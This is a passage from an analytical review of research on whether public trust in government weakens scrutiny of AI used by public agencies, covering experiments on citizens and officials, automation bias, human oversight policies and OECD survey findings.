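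For each topic, each person saw one of five randomly assigned versions. One described officials doing the work. Another described AI doing routine parts of it, with benefits for citizens. The other three described the same benefits, and each added a different risk: the state would become dependent on AI and lose its human expertise, people could not fully contest the AI's decisions, or nobody could see how the AI reached them.

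People who read only about the benefits reported more trust in government than those who read the version about officials (3.7 versus 3.2), but they also felt a greater loss of control over government decisions, by about 0.4 points on a 7-point scale. Adding any of the risks lowered trust below its level in the version about officials and raised the sense of lost control from 4.1 to about 5.4. Between 66% and 71% of those who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

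Good news about AI raised trust in government but lowered perceived control, while information about the risks lowered both. Only the first result fits Shepherd and Kay's account, in which people who feel less in control trust the government more, because the people who felt the greatest loss of control in this experiment trusted it least. One possible reason is that Shepherd and Kay's participants read only that the subject was difficult, and nothing about what could go wrong. If so, complexity increases trust only when people aren't told about the risks, and a single paragraph about them is enough to reverse the effect.

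Wuttke and colleagues expect something like this to happen over time and call it "failure by success". Early gains in efficiency win people over and governments use more AI, until the public notices the drawbacks and turns against it. The experiment can't show whether the public would notice, since the researchers told participants about the drawbacks.

In their pretest with 301 people, those who read that AI decisions are hard to contest agreed less, by 0.9 points, that they could effectively challenge a state decision if it treated them unfairly. Such a warning makes people doubt both the agency and the chances of an objection, so it could reduce trust without increasing complaints.

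### Control and explanations

In *Is everything under control?*, Kleizen and Van Dooren report an experiment in which trust already existed before the treatment. They asked 402 adults in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, about a planned platform through which public bodies could exchange personal data. The platform was not an AI system, though such platforms often supply the data for one. One group read that the government was working on a way for citizens to control who sees their data. A second group instead ticked which organisations they would allow to see eight kinds of data, from tax records to criminal convictions. A third group did both.

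People who got both trusted the project about equally, regardless of their prior trust in the government. In the other two groups, prior trust mattered much more, and people who distrusted the government were wary of the project while those who trusted it were favourable. Control therefore did the most to reassure people with low trust. Kleizen and Van Dooren suspect that people with less information relied on their general opinion of the government. Early complacency would look like this, with people relying on trust in the government when they know little about a particular system.

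However, this part of the analysis was exploratory, and the experiment had no untreated group. The pattern also did not extend to concerns about data exchange, the outcome closest to scrutiny, because the treatments' effect on those concerns did not depend on prior trust. The group that received both treatments had high trust but also the most concerns, so trust and concern can coexist.

The result for the group that only did the exercise is more worrying. This group trusted the project about as much as the group that got both treatments, but had fewer concerns. Yet the exercise gave people no control, and the instructions explained that the researchers only wanted to know what they would choose if it were up to them. Ticking boxes may have made the platform seem safer than the facts justified. An agency could create the same impression with a privacy dashboard that changes very little.

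Explanations are another common remedy. Grimmelikhuijsen's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023) used two scenarios in which a decision went against a person. One was a refused visa, and the other was a suspicion of welfare fraud, where officials have more room for judgement. The paper distinguished accessibility, meaning that outsiders can inspect the algorithm, from explainability, meaning that people can learn why it produced a given result. Explainability increased trust more than accessibility did. It also somewhat increased trust in the official who made the decision, but the effects were not consistent across the scenarios.

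Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025) repeated the test in *A Replication of Explaining Why the Computer Says No*. FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* classes the outcome as mixed because explanations again raised trust, but accessibility also mattered.

An increase in trust is only desirable if the explanation behind it is sound. In two experiments reported in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) found that explaining an algorithm's recommendation raised trust whatever form the explanation took. They suggest that people may be responding to the effort the government makes, regardless of what the explanation contains. If so, a claimant might be satisfied with a polite paragraph that gives the wrong reason for stopping her benefits.

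But an explanation also makes a decision easier to check. If the letter says that the office stopped the payment because she earned 3,000 euros in March, she can see whether she did. An explanation can therefore make people less inclined to check but better able to, and experiments that measure only trust miss this benefit. A better design would give some participants a correct explanation and others an incorrect one, and test who notices the error.

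### Counting objections instead of attitudes

None of these experiments raises trust in government among randomly chosen participants and then measures whether people ask for human review, an appeal or more information. Such an experiment would not be hard to run in a laboratory. Researchers could raise trust in half of the participants, pay everyone by a formula that sometimes gets the amount wrong, and let them spend a few minutes requesting a review. Participants would have something at stake, unlike in a vignette (a short invented scenario). Objecting to a real welfare decision may take an afternoon and a phone call that the claimant dreads, which is much more effort than ticking "strongly disagree" on a survey about welfare software.

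Objections are rare, which makes changes in their rate hard to detect. Suppose that greater trust halves the share of people who challenge a wrong decision, from 2% to 1%. An experiment would need about 2,300 people in each group, all of whom had received a wrong decision, to have the customary 80% chance of detecting the drop. That is nearly four times as many people as took part in the UK study. Most of the experiments above would have missed a drop of this size, though it could greatly affect how long a fault lasts.

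Short treatments are also a poor substitute for lifelong trust. The British participants began with moderate trust at best, and half a minute of reading raised it by half a point. This is weak evidence about a Dane who has dealt with a reliable tax office for forty years and never had to learn how to lodge an objection. Experiments can't assign people to decades of such experience. Devine's Swiss data cover nearly two decades, but they concern redistribution.

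Benefits agencies are in the best position to run a larger test. They send out hundreds of thousands of decision letters, and could randomly vary how prominently they tell recipients that mistakes happen and how to object. They could then count the objections and how many turned out to be justified. Such a trial would change what people believe about one decision more than their trust in government as a whole, but that belief determines whether they check the decision.

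## Experiments on officials

Agencies usually expect officials who receive a system's advice to catch its mistakes. According to the complacency hypothesis, officials catch fewer of them where trust in government is high. Experimenters have mostly studied the narrower question of whether people given a computer's advice still look at the other evidence. That research began in aviation.

### Pilots and false alarms

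In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied automation bias for NASA. In one experiment, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, 80 students flew simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target and pressed buttons when the plane passed certain points on a map or when gauges went into the red. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but the map and gauges were always right.

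Out of 100 events, the aid gave no prompt for six and a wrong instruction for another six. Missing an event because the aid gave no prompt is an error of omission, and following a wrong instruction is an error of commission. On average, students with the aid missed 2.4 of the six events without prompts, compared with 0.2 for students without the aid. Students with the aid also followed 3.9 of the six wrong instructions on average, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

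The aid still helped overall. Students who had it handled 89 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 84 for those without it, because they did better on the 88 events where it worked. By the same figures, it would have done more harm than good if it had failed on more than about a fifth of events, assuming students checked it no more often.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a display showed a false engine fire warning. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, and afterwards said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots were also likely to remember seeing expected signs that had not been there.

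The researchers proposed four causes:

- People avoid mental effort when they can.
- They slack off when they share a task, even with a machine.
- They feel less responsible for the result.
- They treat the computer as an authority.

The students' answers fit the third cause best. Those who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. The role of trust in the aid is less clear. On average, the students underrated the aid they were following, putting its reliability at about 82% when it was 94%. Skitka's text and table are inconsistent on whether those who thought the aid more reliable made more errors or fewer.

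Skitka also tested remedies on 144 other students. Adding a second crew member, telling students that they must verify every instruction, and putting the word "Verify" on the screen made no difference. Explaining the two kinds of error and how to avoid them reduced errors of commission from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six but had no effect on omissions. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, although those who already felt accountable double-checked more.

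Skitka gave people written scenarios that showed a computer's advice beside gauge readings and stated how reliable each was. Automation bias disappeared, and people tended to follow the more reliable source. She concluded that people with an automated aid fail to look for other evidence but use it sensibly when they have it.

### A score against a written evaluation

The best-known test in public administration is Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (2022). They asked Dutch participants to imagine sitting on a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. The first two studies used ordinary citizens, a reasonable choice because lay people can sit on such boards in the Netherlands. The third used civil servants from national and local government.

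Each teacher had a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation. Half of the participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

The table shows how many chose to let the lowest-scoring teacher go:

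| Study | Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from consultants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 2 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for a form of automation bias, a greater willingness to follow an algorithm than a human expert, and did not find it in any of the studies. The differences among citizens were small and could be due to chance, while civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In every group, more than three quarters of participants chose to dismiss the teacher with the worst written evaluation.

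Even the few who "followed" the algorithm may not have done so deliberately. In Study 1, 11.2% of the algorithm group chose the third teacher, who came last on neither measure. Almost as many people chose this teacher as chose the one with the lowest score, so careless answers could explain much of both figures.

This is good evidence that people don't defer to a number just because a computer produced it, but weaker evidence about how caseworkers in a benefits office would behave. The participants saw the score and the evaluation in one small table, much like the people in Skitka's scenarios, who also showed no bias. A caseworker may have to open a long file to find out that a score is wrong, and the cockpit studies suggest that people fail at this kind of checking. The participants also made only one such decision. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that deference could grow as officials get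 used to systems that usually work.

### Stereotypes, before and after a scandal

Study 2 also tested selective adherence. For about half of the participants, the lowest-scoring teacher had a typical Dutch surname, and for the rest she was called El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 8.6% let the teacher with the Dutch name go and 12.3% the one with the Moroccan name.

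The result is fragile. It is significant at the usual threshold only in a one-sided test, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc justify by having registered the expected direction in advance. It is no longer significant when they exclude people who had not read the task properly. Most of the difference comes from the group with human advice. The share rose from 6.2% for the Dutch name to 12.9% for the Moroccan one when consultants had produced the score, but only from 10.6% to 11.6% when an algorithm had. The contrast between the two groups could be due to chance, so the study does not show that algorithms reduce prejudice. But it contains very little evidence of selective adherence to algorithms in particular.

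The pattern reversed among civil servants. They let the teacher go in 8.3% of cases if she had a Dutch name and 5.0% if she had a Moroccan one. They answered in February 2021, a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits affair, in which the tax authorities had used a discriminatory risk-scoring system. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made the civil servants alert to both algorithms and discrimination.

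That is plausible, because a third of the civil servants mentioned the affair when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the aversion to the algorithm was smaller (6.9% followed it, against 8.8% for the consultants) and could be due to chance.

However, nobody had given civil servants the same task before the scandal, so their answers cannot be compared with earlier ones. Their training may make them less prejudiced than other citizens, regardless of the scandal. They may also have wanted to look fair, especially since the invitation came from a panel with links to the government. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider both explanations and find them less convincing, partly because other researchers have found discrimination among professional officials. The comparison with the 498 does not settle the question,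 because people who follow the news about government software may already have been wary of it.

If the scandal did make officials alert, their scrutiny depends on recent events as well as on general trust. That alertness would help the victims of the next faulty system more than those of the first, and only while it lasts. The study could not measure how long that would be.

### Advice that confirms what people think

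*‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports a smaller experiment with 124 police officers in the Netherlands. The officers read about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and chose one of two places to wait for the fleeing suspects. An AI system recommended one of the two. The researchers knew from earlier interviews which place officers would favour. After a cash machine robbery, for example, officers expect the robbers to head for the motorway.

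On a 7-point scale, officers' trust averaged about 5.3 for recommendations that matched this professional judgment and 4.7 to 5.0 for those that contradicted it. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers follow AI when it confirms what they already thought, rather than trusting it blindly.

Neither place was wrong, though, so the experiment could not show whether officers catch mistakes. Officers also still rated their trust in the contradicting advice above the midpoint of the scale. If the conclusion holds, officers will correct errors that look odd to them and let through those that match their prejudices. This matters for systems trained on past cases, because they can pick up the same prejudices.

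Explanations did not significantly change the officers' trust, unlike that of the citizens in the experiments described earlier, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested explanations of predictive policing on retired police officers and lay people. Combining text and visuals raised the retired officers' trust but did not improve decisions.

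The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment on whether people prevent a system from discriminating. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen had done.

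A third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals who were warned about the generic system relied on it no less than the others relied on the fair system. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The fair system removed the preference for women but not the one for Germans. The generic system shifted choices against women and Italians.

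None of them followed the advice closely. Even when the system gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following its recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. Yet the advice still influenced them enough to pass on the system's discrimination. A high override rate therefore does not show that oversight works, because people can override the wrong recommendations.

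Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that the professionals overrode the fair system to suit their own preferences and followed the generic one more when it agreed with them. Their statistical results only partly support this. Personal preferences affected choices, but about as much without a system as with either one.

These participants were private-sector employees playing for a few euros. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite a study of real officials, in which Megan Stevenson compared decisions in Kentucky before and after a 2011 reform that required judges to consider risk scores before trial. Judges released more defendants at first, but within a few years the increase had almost disappeared. They were also more likely to override a low score for a black defendant than for a white defendant with a similar score. A before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of the scores as cleanly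 as an experiment can, but this one followed judges for years as they made decisions with real consequences.

### Experience and newer systems

Knowing more about AI may help prevent overreliance on it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task in a national security setting, with advice from a human or an AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, but this levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, and the study tested a theory about knowledge of AI, so it provides little evidence about trust in government even though it covered nine countries.

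*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the general public with people at the United States Military Academy. The military group had better-calibrated views of AI and was less prone to automation bias, which the paper links to training in decision-making and in AI. Training may therefore reduce automation bias more than a reminder to check does, as it did for Skitka's students. But the two groups differ in many other ways, and the study did not assign people to military training at random.

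*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes two recent experiments that found clearer signs of deference than the Dutch studies did. In the first, 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in samples, with and without AI help. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, they adopted a recommendation that contradicted their own assessment. This improved 29 estimates and made 38 worse. Time pressure made such mistakes larger but not more common.

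In the second, participants decided whether to cooperate with a stranger whose earlier choices they had seen. Of those who thought the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did so when advice labelled as AI-generated encouraged it. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. This is the pattern that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc looked for and did not find, although a game between strangers is very different from an official decision.

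Generative AI gives reasons with its advice, which makes the advice sound more persuasive. Rønning's *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment* (2026) imitates this with pre-written messages instead of a live model. Its main sample is 102 people with experience of leading others, recruited through social media and professional networks. About half get good AI advice on two business cases, while the rest get none. On a third case, everyone then gets misleading advice to spend another $10 million launching a product that will probably lose money, on the grounds that the company has already spent $90 million on it.

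The experiment tests whether good advice makes people more willing to accept bad advice later, which is how complacency about a reliable system would develop. Rønning finished collecting data in September 2026, and the trial's public registration contains no results as of November. With about 50 people in each group, the trial will probably detect only a large effect.

### Trust in the machine and trust in the employer

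These experiments provide more evidence about trust in tools than about trust in institutions. Skitka asked students how reliable the aid was. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked about perceptions of algorithms, and attributed the scores to a fictional evaluation body. Selten and colleagues measured trust in each recommendation and in technology generally. Gaudeul and colleagues asked what professionals thought of the AI system, and Rønning recorded trust in AI. None reports how much participants trusted the organisation behind the tool, and none varied it.

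An official can have one kind of trust without the other. She may know little about a fraud score but assume that her agency tested it properly. Or she may think the score is poor but follow it to protect herself. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not consider risk-assessment tools particularly reliable but preferred to use them because this reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions. They also describe doctors who hesitate to depart from a prescription-monitoring system because it could flag them as overprescribers. To an outside observer, all of these people agree with the computer, but a campaign to make officials more sceptical of AI would help only with those who assume that the tool was tested properly.

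The best evidence about employers comes from Gaudeul and colleagues' interviews and workshops with 13 of their professionals. They saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines, but this loyalty or obedience does not require trust.

Trust in an employer could also increase scrutiny. A caseworker who expects her managers to listen has more reason to report a fault than one who expects them to punish her. As with citizens and appeal bodies, researchers can't determine from theory alone which effect is larger. In an experiment, they could tell a random half of officials that their own agency had tested a tool, then count how many in each group open the file and how many report a problem.

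Even alert officials can't make up for bad decisions by their leaders. *What is Human in Judgment?* notes that an armed force could adopt flawed AI because of its senior leaders' choices, even if no operator showed automation bias. The same could happen in a benefits agency.

### The human reviewer as a safeguard

Many laws and policies rely on a person to review what an algorithm recommends. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. He also argues that the policies make matters worse, because the promise of a human reviewer makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it.

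The second objection applies even if reviewers catch many mistakes. The invented fraud system from the first section flags 5,000 people, of whom 4,000 owe nothing. Reviewers who catch half of these mistakes appear to save 2,000 people from a false accusation, but the other 2,000 are still accused. If the agency would never have dared to use the system without reviewers, their presence has led to those 2,000 false accusations.

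Green argues that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the planned form of human oversight works, before the public and its representatives approve it. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises the Joint Research Centre's experiment, calls for moving from individual overseers to a wider system of technical measures, training, clear rules on when to override, and monitoring of results. Ruschemeier and Hondrich, in *Automation bias in public administration*, argue that the sharp legal distinction between "fully automated" and "human" decisions is untenable.

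One reply to Green is that officials do override algorithms, as most of the Dutch civil servants did. This answers the claim that officials follow algorithms blindly, but the Italian and German professionals also often overrode their systems and still passed on the discrimination.

Another reply is to design systems that make people think. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the system without checking evidence that was easily available, which they regard as a kind of negligence. In the strong form, she has seen the contrary evidence and defers to the system anyway. They think this is wrong because it undermines her autonomy and her duty to exercise judgment. In one of their examples, a loan officer thinks an applicant is probably creditworthy and knows that the scoring system's data include few people with irregular incomes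 like his, but rejects him because the system has usually been right.

A sceptic could say that deferring to a system with a good record is rational for someone who is unsure. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that her trust should match the system's actual abilities in the case at hand, however confident she feels. This standard suits the case of the loan officer, who knew about the system's weakness, better than that of the pathologists. There, they count the 38 worsened estimates as bias and the 29 improved ones as good use of advice, although an expert could have changed her mind for the same reason whether her estimate got worse or better.

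They propose countering both forms with "epistemic friction", features that slow the user down and prompt reflection. A reflection machine questions the user about her decision, and a defeater gives her a reason to doubt the recommendation. Skitka's results suggest that the details of such features matter, since displaying the word "Verify" on the screen had no effect. A defeater such as "this system has seen few applicants with irregular incomes" would at least show the loan officer what to check.

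Friction also takes time. Under Jovchevski and colleagues' definition, an official whose workload makes checking unreasonable does not have automation bias, so an office could be free of the bias and still approve every flag. Spending five more minutes on each of the 5,000 flagged files would take about 417 hours, or a little over ten weeks of one official's work. That time is well spent if it spares even a few hundred people a false accusation, but wasted if reviewers just click through the questions. An agency could test this by mixing in some files with known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

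## Surveys of trust and of attitudes to government AI

Surveys in dozens of countries measure the trust people already have after years of dealing with the state, whereas experiments can raise trust by half a point for a few minutes. Surveys can show whether people who trust the government also expect it to use AI well, but they rarely record whether anyone checked a decision.

### The OECD's trust survey

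The OECD ran the third round of its trust survey in 2025 and published the results in June 2026. The survey covered 33 member countries and five candidates for membership, and 76,927 people gave valid answers, most of them between September and December.

In most countries about 2,000 people answered online. They belonged to panels of people who had signed up for market research, and the polling firm filled quotas for age, sex, education and region, according to a technical annex (OECD, 2026). A sample that matches the population on these four traits can still differ from it in other ways. People who join online panels are probably more comfortable with technology than the general population, which matters more for a question about AI than for one about the police. Finland, Iceland, Ireland, Mexico and Norway organised their own fieldwork. Finland sampled from its census database, and Mexico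 used face-to-face interviews.

The main question was how much people trust the national government, from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). On average across the member countries, 40% answered 6 or more, 15% answered 5 and 43% answered 4 or less. According to the OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026), a majority answered 6 or more in only eight countries: Australia, Canada, Iceland, Korea, Luxembourg, Mexico, Norway and Switzerland.

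Denmark, Finland and Sweden, standard examples of high trust, are missing from that list. One reason may be that "the national government" makes many people think of the politicians in office. The OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026) reports that 54% of those who voted for a governing party trust the government, and 28% of those who did not. People trust the police, the courts, local government and the civil service significantly more than the national government, according to the OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026). For a study of benefits software, trust in the civil service would be the better measure.

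Trust in the national government can also change quickly. The OECD (2024) reported that it fell by 16 points in Norway between 2021 and 2023, to 48%. By 2025 a majority trusted the government again. The quality of Norwegian public offices can hardly have fallen and recovered that fast. Sorting countries into "high trust" and "low trust" by a single year's figure could therefore have put Norway in either group.

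### What people expect of government AI

The 2025 round was the first to include a question on government AI. People rated, again from 0 to 10, how confident they were that government agencies using AI in the future would achieve each of six outcomes. The table shows how many answered 6 or more.

| Outcome | Confident |
| --- | --- |
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
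| Human oversight and final say in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about how and where agencies use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

More people believe in the efficiency gains than in the safeguards. The OECD also found that 35% of people were confident about none of the six outcomes, 25% about one or two, 19% about three or four, and 22% about five or six. It calls the first group "very skeptical", which is too strong for some of them, because the group includes anyone who answered a neutral 5 to all six questions. Up to a quarter of the answers to each question were neutral or "don't know".

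People don't simply transfer their trust in government to its AI. Trust in the national government is slightly higher among older people, but so is doubt about AI, and by much more: 41% of people over 50 were confident in none of the six outcomes, compared with 24% of those under 30. Similarly, 52% of people think that public agencies would use their data only for legitimate purposes, while 32% expect agencies that use AI to protect it. (The two questions differ, since an agency can use data legitimately and still let hackers in, so AI may not explain the whole gap.)

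In an earlier OECD survey, from 2024, 44% of respondents were confident that AI would be used to help assess benefit applications only when this was safe and trustworthy.

### Trusting people and trusting countries

The OECD found that people who trust their government tend to be more optimistic about its use of AI, but countries where more people trust the government are not necessarily more optimistic. This is its most important finding for the complacency hypothesis. Most people in Norway and Iceland trust their government, yet over 40% of people there are confident in none of the six outcomes. Most people in Switzerland and Korea also trust their government, and those countries have notably more optimists than others. Estonia, Ireland, Latvia, Slovakia and the United Kingdom are about as sceptical as Norway, but fewer people there trust the government.

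Three invented countries show how both patterns can hold at once:

| Country | Trust the government | Optimistic, among those who trust it | Optimistic, among the rest | Optimistic overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | 30% | 10% | 22% |
| B | 60% | 50% | 30% | 42% |
| C | 40% | 44% | 24% | 32% |

In every country, the share of people who are optimistic is 20 percentage points higher among those who trust the government than among those who don't. But average optimism in the two high-trust countries, A and B, is 32%, the same as in C. Something other than trust lowers optimism in A and raises it in B, both among people who trust the government and among those who don't. It could be experience with digital services, recent news about a failed system, or higher standards.

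So we cannot infer from the pattern among individuals that Norwegians as a nation are complacent about AI, or from Norway's scepticism that its trusting citizens are as wary as its distrustful ones. The comparison between countries shows only that trusting countries are not always more optimistic, and a weak relationship would be hard to detect in a sample of 33.

Differences in fieldwork may explain part of the contrast between countries. Over 40% of respondents were confident in none of the outcomes in three of the five member countries that organised their own fieldwork (Iceland, Ireland and Norway), but in only four of the 28 that used the polling firm's online panels. Switzerland and Korea both used the panels. If panel members like technology more than other people do, Norway and Iceland would look more sceptical than Switzerland even if their populations felt the same. With so few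 countries, the pattern could be chance, and the difference in fieldwork can't explain the scepticism in Estonia or the United Kingdom, which also used the panels.

### Confidence in regulation

The OECD also used a regression to find out which people are confident about more of the six outcomes. The analysis compares people only with others in the same country, and holds constant their age, sex, education, knowledge of AI and views on many aspects of government. The biggest difference was between people who expect the government to regulate new technologies appropriately and people who don't:

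| Comparison | Additional outcomes, out of six |
| --- | --- |
| Expects appropriate regulation of new technologies | 0.75 |
| Could explain AI to others, compared with not knowing what it is | 0.74 |
| Thinks the government balances the interests of current and future generations | 0.40 |
| Thinks the country will reduce its greenhouse gas emissions | 0.39 |
| Aged 18–29, compared with 50 and over | 0.35 |
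| Thinks agencies use personal data only for legitimate purposes | 0.25 |
| Man, compared with woman | 0.21 |

People who trust the national government and the civil service were also confident about more outcomes, but the difference was smaller than for regulation.

The figure for regulation is less impressive than it looks, because the question about regulating new technologies gave artificial intelligence as its example, so the OECD was to some extent asking people the same thing twice. The figures for trust are also hard to interpret, because a person's trust in the government probably consists partly of beliefs such as "they use evidence" and "they protect my data". The regression holds these beliefs constant, so it measures only the rest of trust. In a related analysis of factors associated with trust, the OECD warns that its explanatory variables are all correlated and that influence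 probably runs in both directions.

Still, the result fits the differences between some countries. Across the OECD, 42% expect appropriate regulation. The share is 60% in Switzerland and 54% in Korea, but 33% in Estonia, 30% in Ireland, 28% in Slovakia and 26% in Latvia.

If people are optimistic because they think a regulator is watching, they are relying on it to do the checking. This is harmless if the regulator does check, but a problem if it waits for those same people to complain. Some of the confidence may also be misplaced, since most OECD governments don't audit their AI systems after introducing them.

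### Surveys that point in different directions

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI and concluded that trust in an institution can substitute for confidence in its AI. This is plausible for people who have to judge a system they know nothing about. However, only 21 of the publications dealt with public administration.

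The OECD's pattern among individuals also appears in Britain and Japan. *Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) analyses answers from 987 British and 2,157 Japanese people, collected online in November 2024. Respondents rated, from 1 to 5, how far they would support AI performing simple or complex tasks in public administration. Support for simple tasks averaged 2.7 in Britain and 3.1 in Japan, while support for complex tasks averaged 2.2 and 2.8.

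People with more trust in government were more supportive in both countries. Moving from the lowest to the highest of the seven levels of trust went with 0.8 points more support for AI in simple tasks in Britain and about 0.5 points more in Japan. These differences shrank to about 0.4 and 0.3 when Pickering and colleagues also accounted for whether people found AI frightening, beneficial and personally useful. For complex tasks in Britain, the remaining difference could be due to chance. Around half of the British link for simple tasks therefore overlaps with general attitudes to AI. The survey can't show whether trust in government makes people like AI or whether something else, such as a hopeful temperament, produces both.

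A survey of three other countries, chosen to represent different types of welfare state, found the reverse. Kaun, Larsson and Masso (2024), in *Automation scenarios*, presented three uses of automated decision-making to 1,500 people in Estonia, 2,001 in Germany and 1,000 in Sweden. The first sorted job seekers into groups for training and support, the second scored the risk that a child would come to harm at home, and the third used facial recognition to pick out people for the police to stop and search, with a fairly high rate of false matches.

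Germans were the most favourable to the employment system, Swedes to the child welfare system and Estonians to the police system, so attitudes were not consistently more favourable in any type of welfare state. All the differences were small. But in all three countries, people with more trust in institutions such as parliament, the police and the courts were less favourable to all three systems. This relationship was statistically significant except for the employment system in Sweden.

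One explanation for the negative link with trust is that Kaun and colleagues held constant how suitable people thought automated decisions were in settings such as public administration and health care. If trusting people generally find automation more suitable, this removes that part of the relationship. Among people who found automation equally suitable, those with more trust liked these particular uses less. Pickering and colleagues also controlled for general attitudes to AI, but in their data the link with trust weakened without reversing.

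The scenarios may matter as well. "AI performing simple tasks" sounds harmless, but a camera that sends the police after the wrong person does not. People who trust the police and social workers may also prefer to leave these decisions to them. If so, trust in institutions can make people warier of software that takes over an institution's work, which is the opposite of what the complacency hypothesis leads one to expect. (The interviews took place in autumn 2021, a year before ChatGPT, so attitudes may have changed since then.)

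People who said they knew their rights over data used in automated decisions were less favourable to the child welfare system in Germany and Estonia, and to the police system in Sweden. An agency that explains how to object may therefore make its software less popular, but that would be a reasonable trade-off for more justified objections.

Denmark has surveyed public trust in digital government every year since 2021. *Trust in Digital Government*, from the Danish Agency for Digital Government, uses a representative survey, which had 4,015 respondents aged 15 to 89 in 2025. The agency says citizens need to trust that digital services work, that official mail arrives on time, and that authorities handle data safely and for a proper purpose. People notice when a letter fails to arrive, but not when a fraud model running in the background scores them wrongly.

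*Supportive but apprehensive* (Holm, Duke and colleagues, 2025) found that Danes were ambivalent about a planned public health project that combines AI, big data and surveillance. Someone who is both supportive and apprehensive has no obvious place on a scale from 0 to 10. She might choose 5, and the OECD would then count her as neutral, like someone with no strong feelings.

### Who distrusts

National averages hide large differences between groups. The table shows the share of people who trust their national government, averaged across the OECD countries in the 2025 survey:

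| Group | Trust | Comparison group | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worried about household finances | 35% | Not worried | 53% |
| Belongs to a group that faces discrimination | 31% | Does not | 45% |
| Did not finish upper secondary school | 34% | Has a post-secondary degree | 48% |
| Feels that people like them have no say in government | 22% | Feels that they do | 69% |

The same people tend to have doubts about government AI. Among those who did not finish upper secondary school, 42% were confident in none of the six outcomes, compared with 28% of the highly educated. The share was 40% among people who feel they may face discrimination. Among those who feel financially insecure, it was 37%, only slightly above the average of 35%.

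Some groups may distrust the government even in a country where most people trust it. Switzerland and Luxembourg both have majority trust, but in Switzerland trust is 35 percentage points higher among highly educated people than among those with little education. In Luxembourg it is 26 points lower among people who belong to a group that faces discrimination than among everyone else. These groups are more likely to depend on benefits, and members of minorities have more to fear from biased software. A benefits office in such a country could easily have clients who mostly distrust the government.

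The gaps shrink to between two and four points when the OECD holds other characteristics and people's views of government constant. The distrust is still real, because much of the shrinkage comes from controlling for views that are part of distrust itself. People with money worries, for example, also rate the government's performance lower. The survey may even understate the distrust, because an online panel can't include people who never go online.

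So the people most exposed to errors often don't have complacent attitudes, but their distrust doesn't necessarily make them object. Only 31% of people in the OECD countries feel that people like them have a say in what the government does, and those who feel they don't are far more likely to distrust it. People who feel this way and distrust the government resemble the person in the earlier model who distrusts both the agency and the appeal body, and so doesn't object. Having a say in politics is different from having a chance of winning an appeal, but people who have given up on influencing the government may well expect an appeal to fail too.

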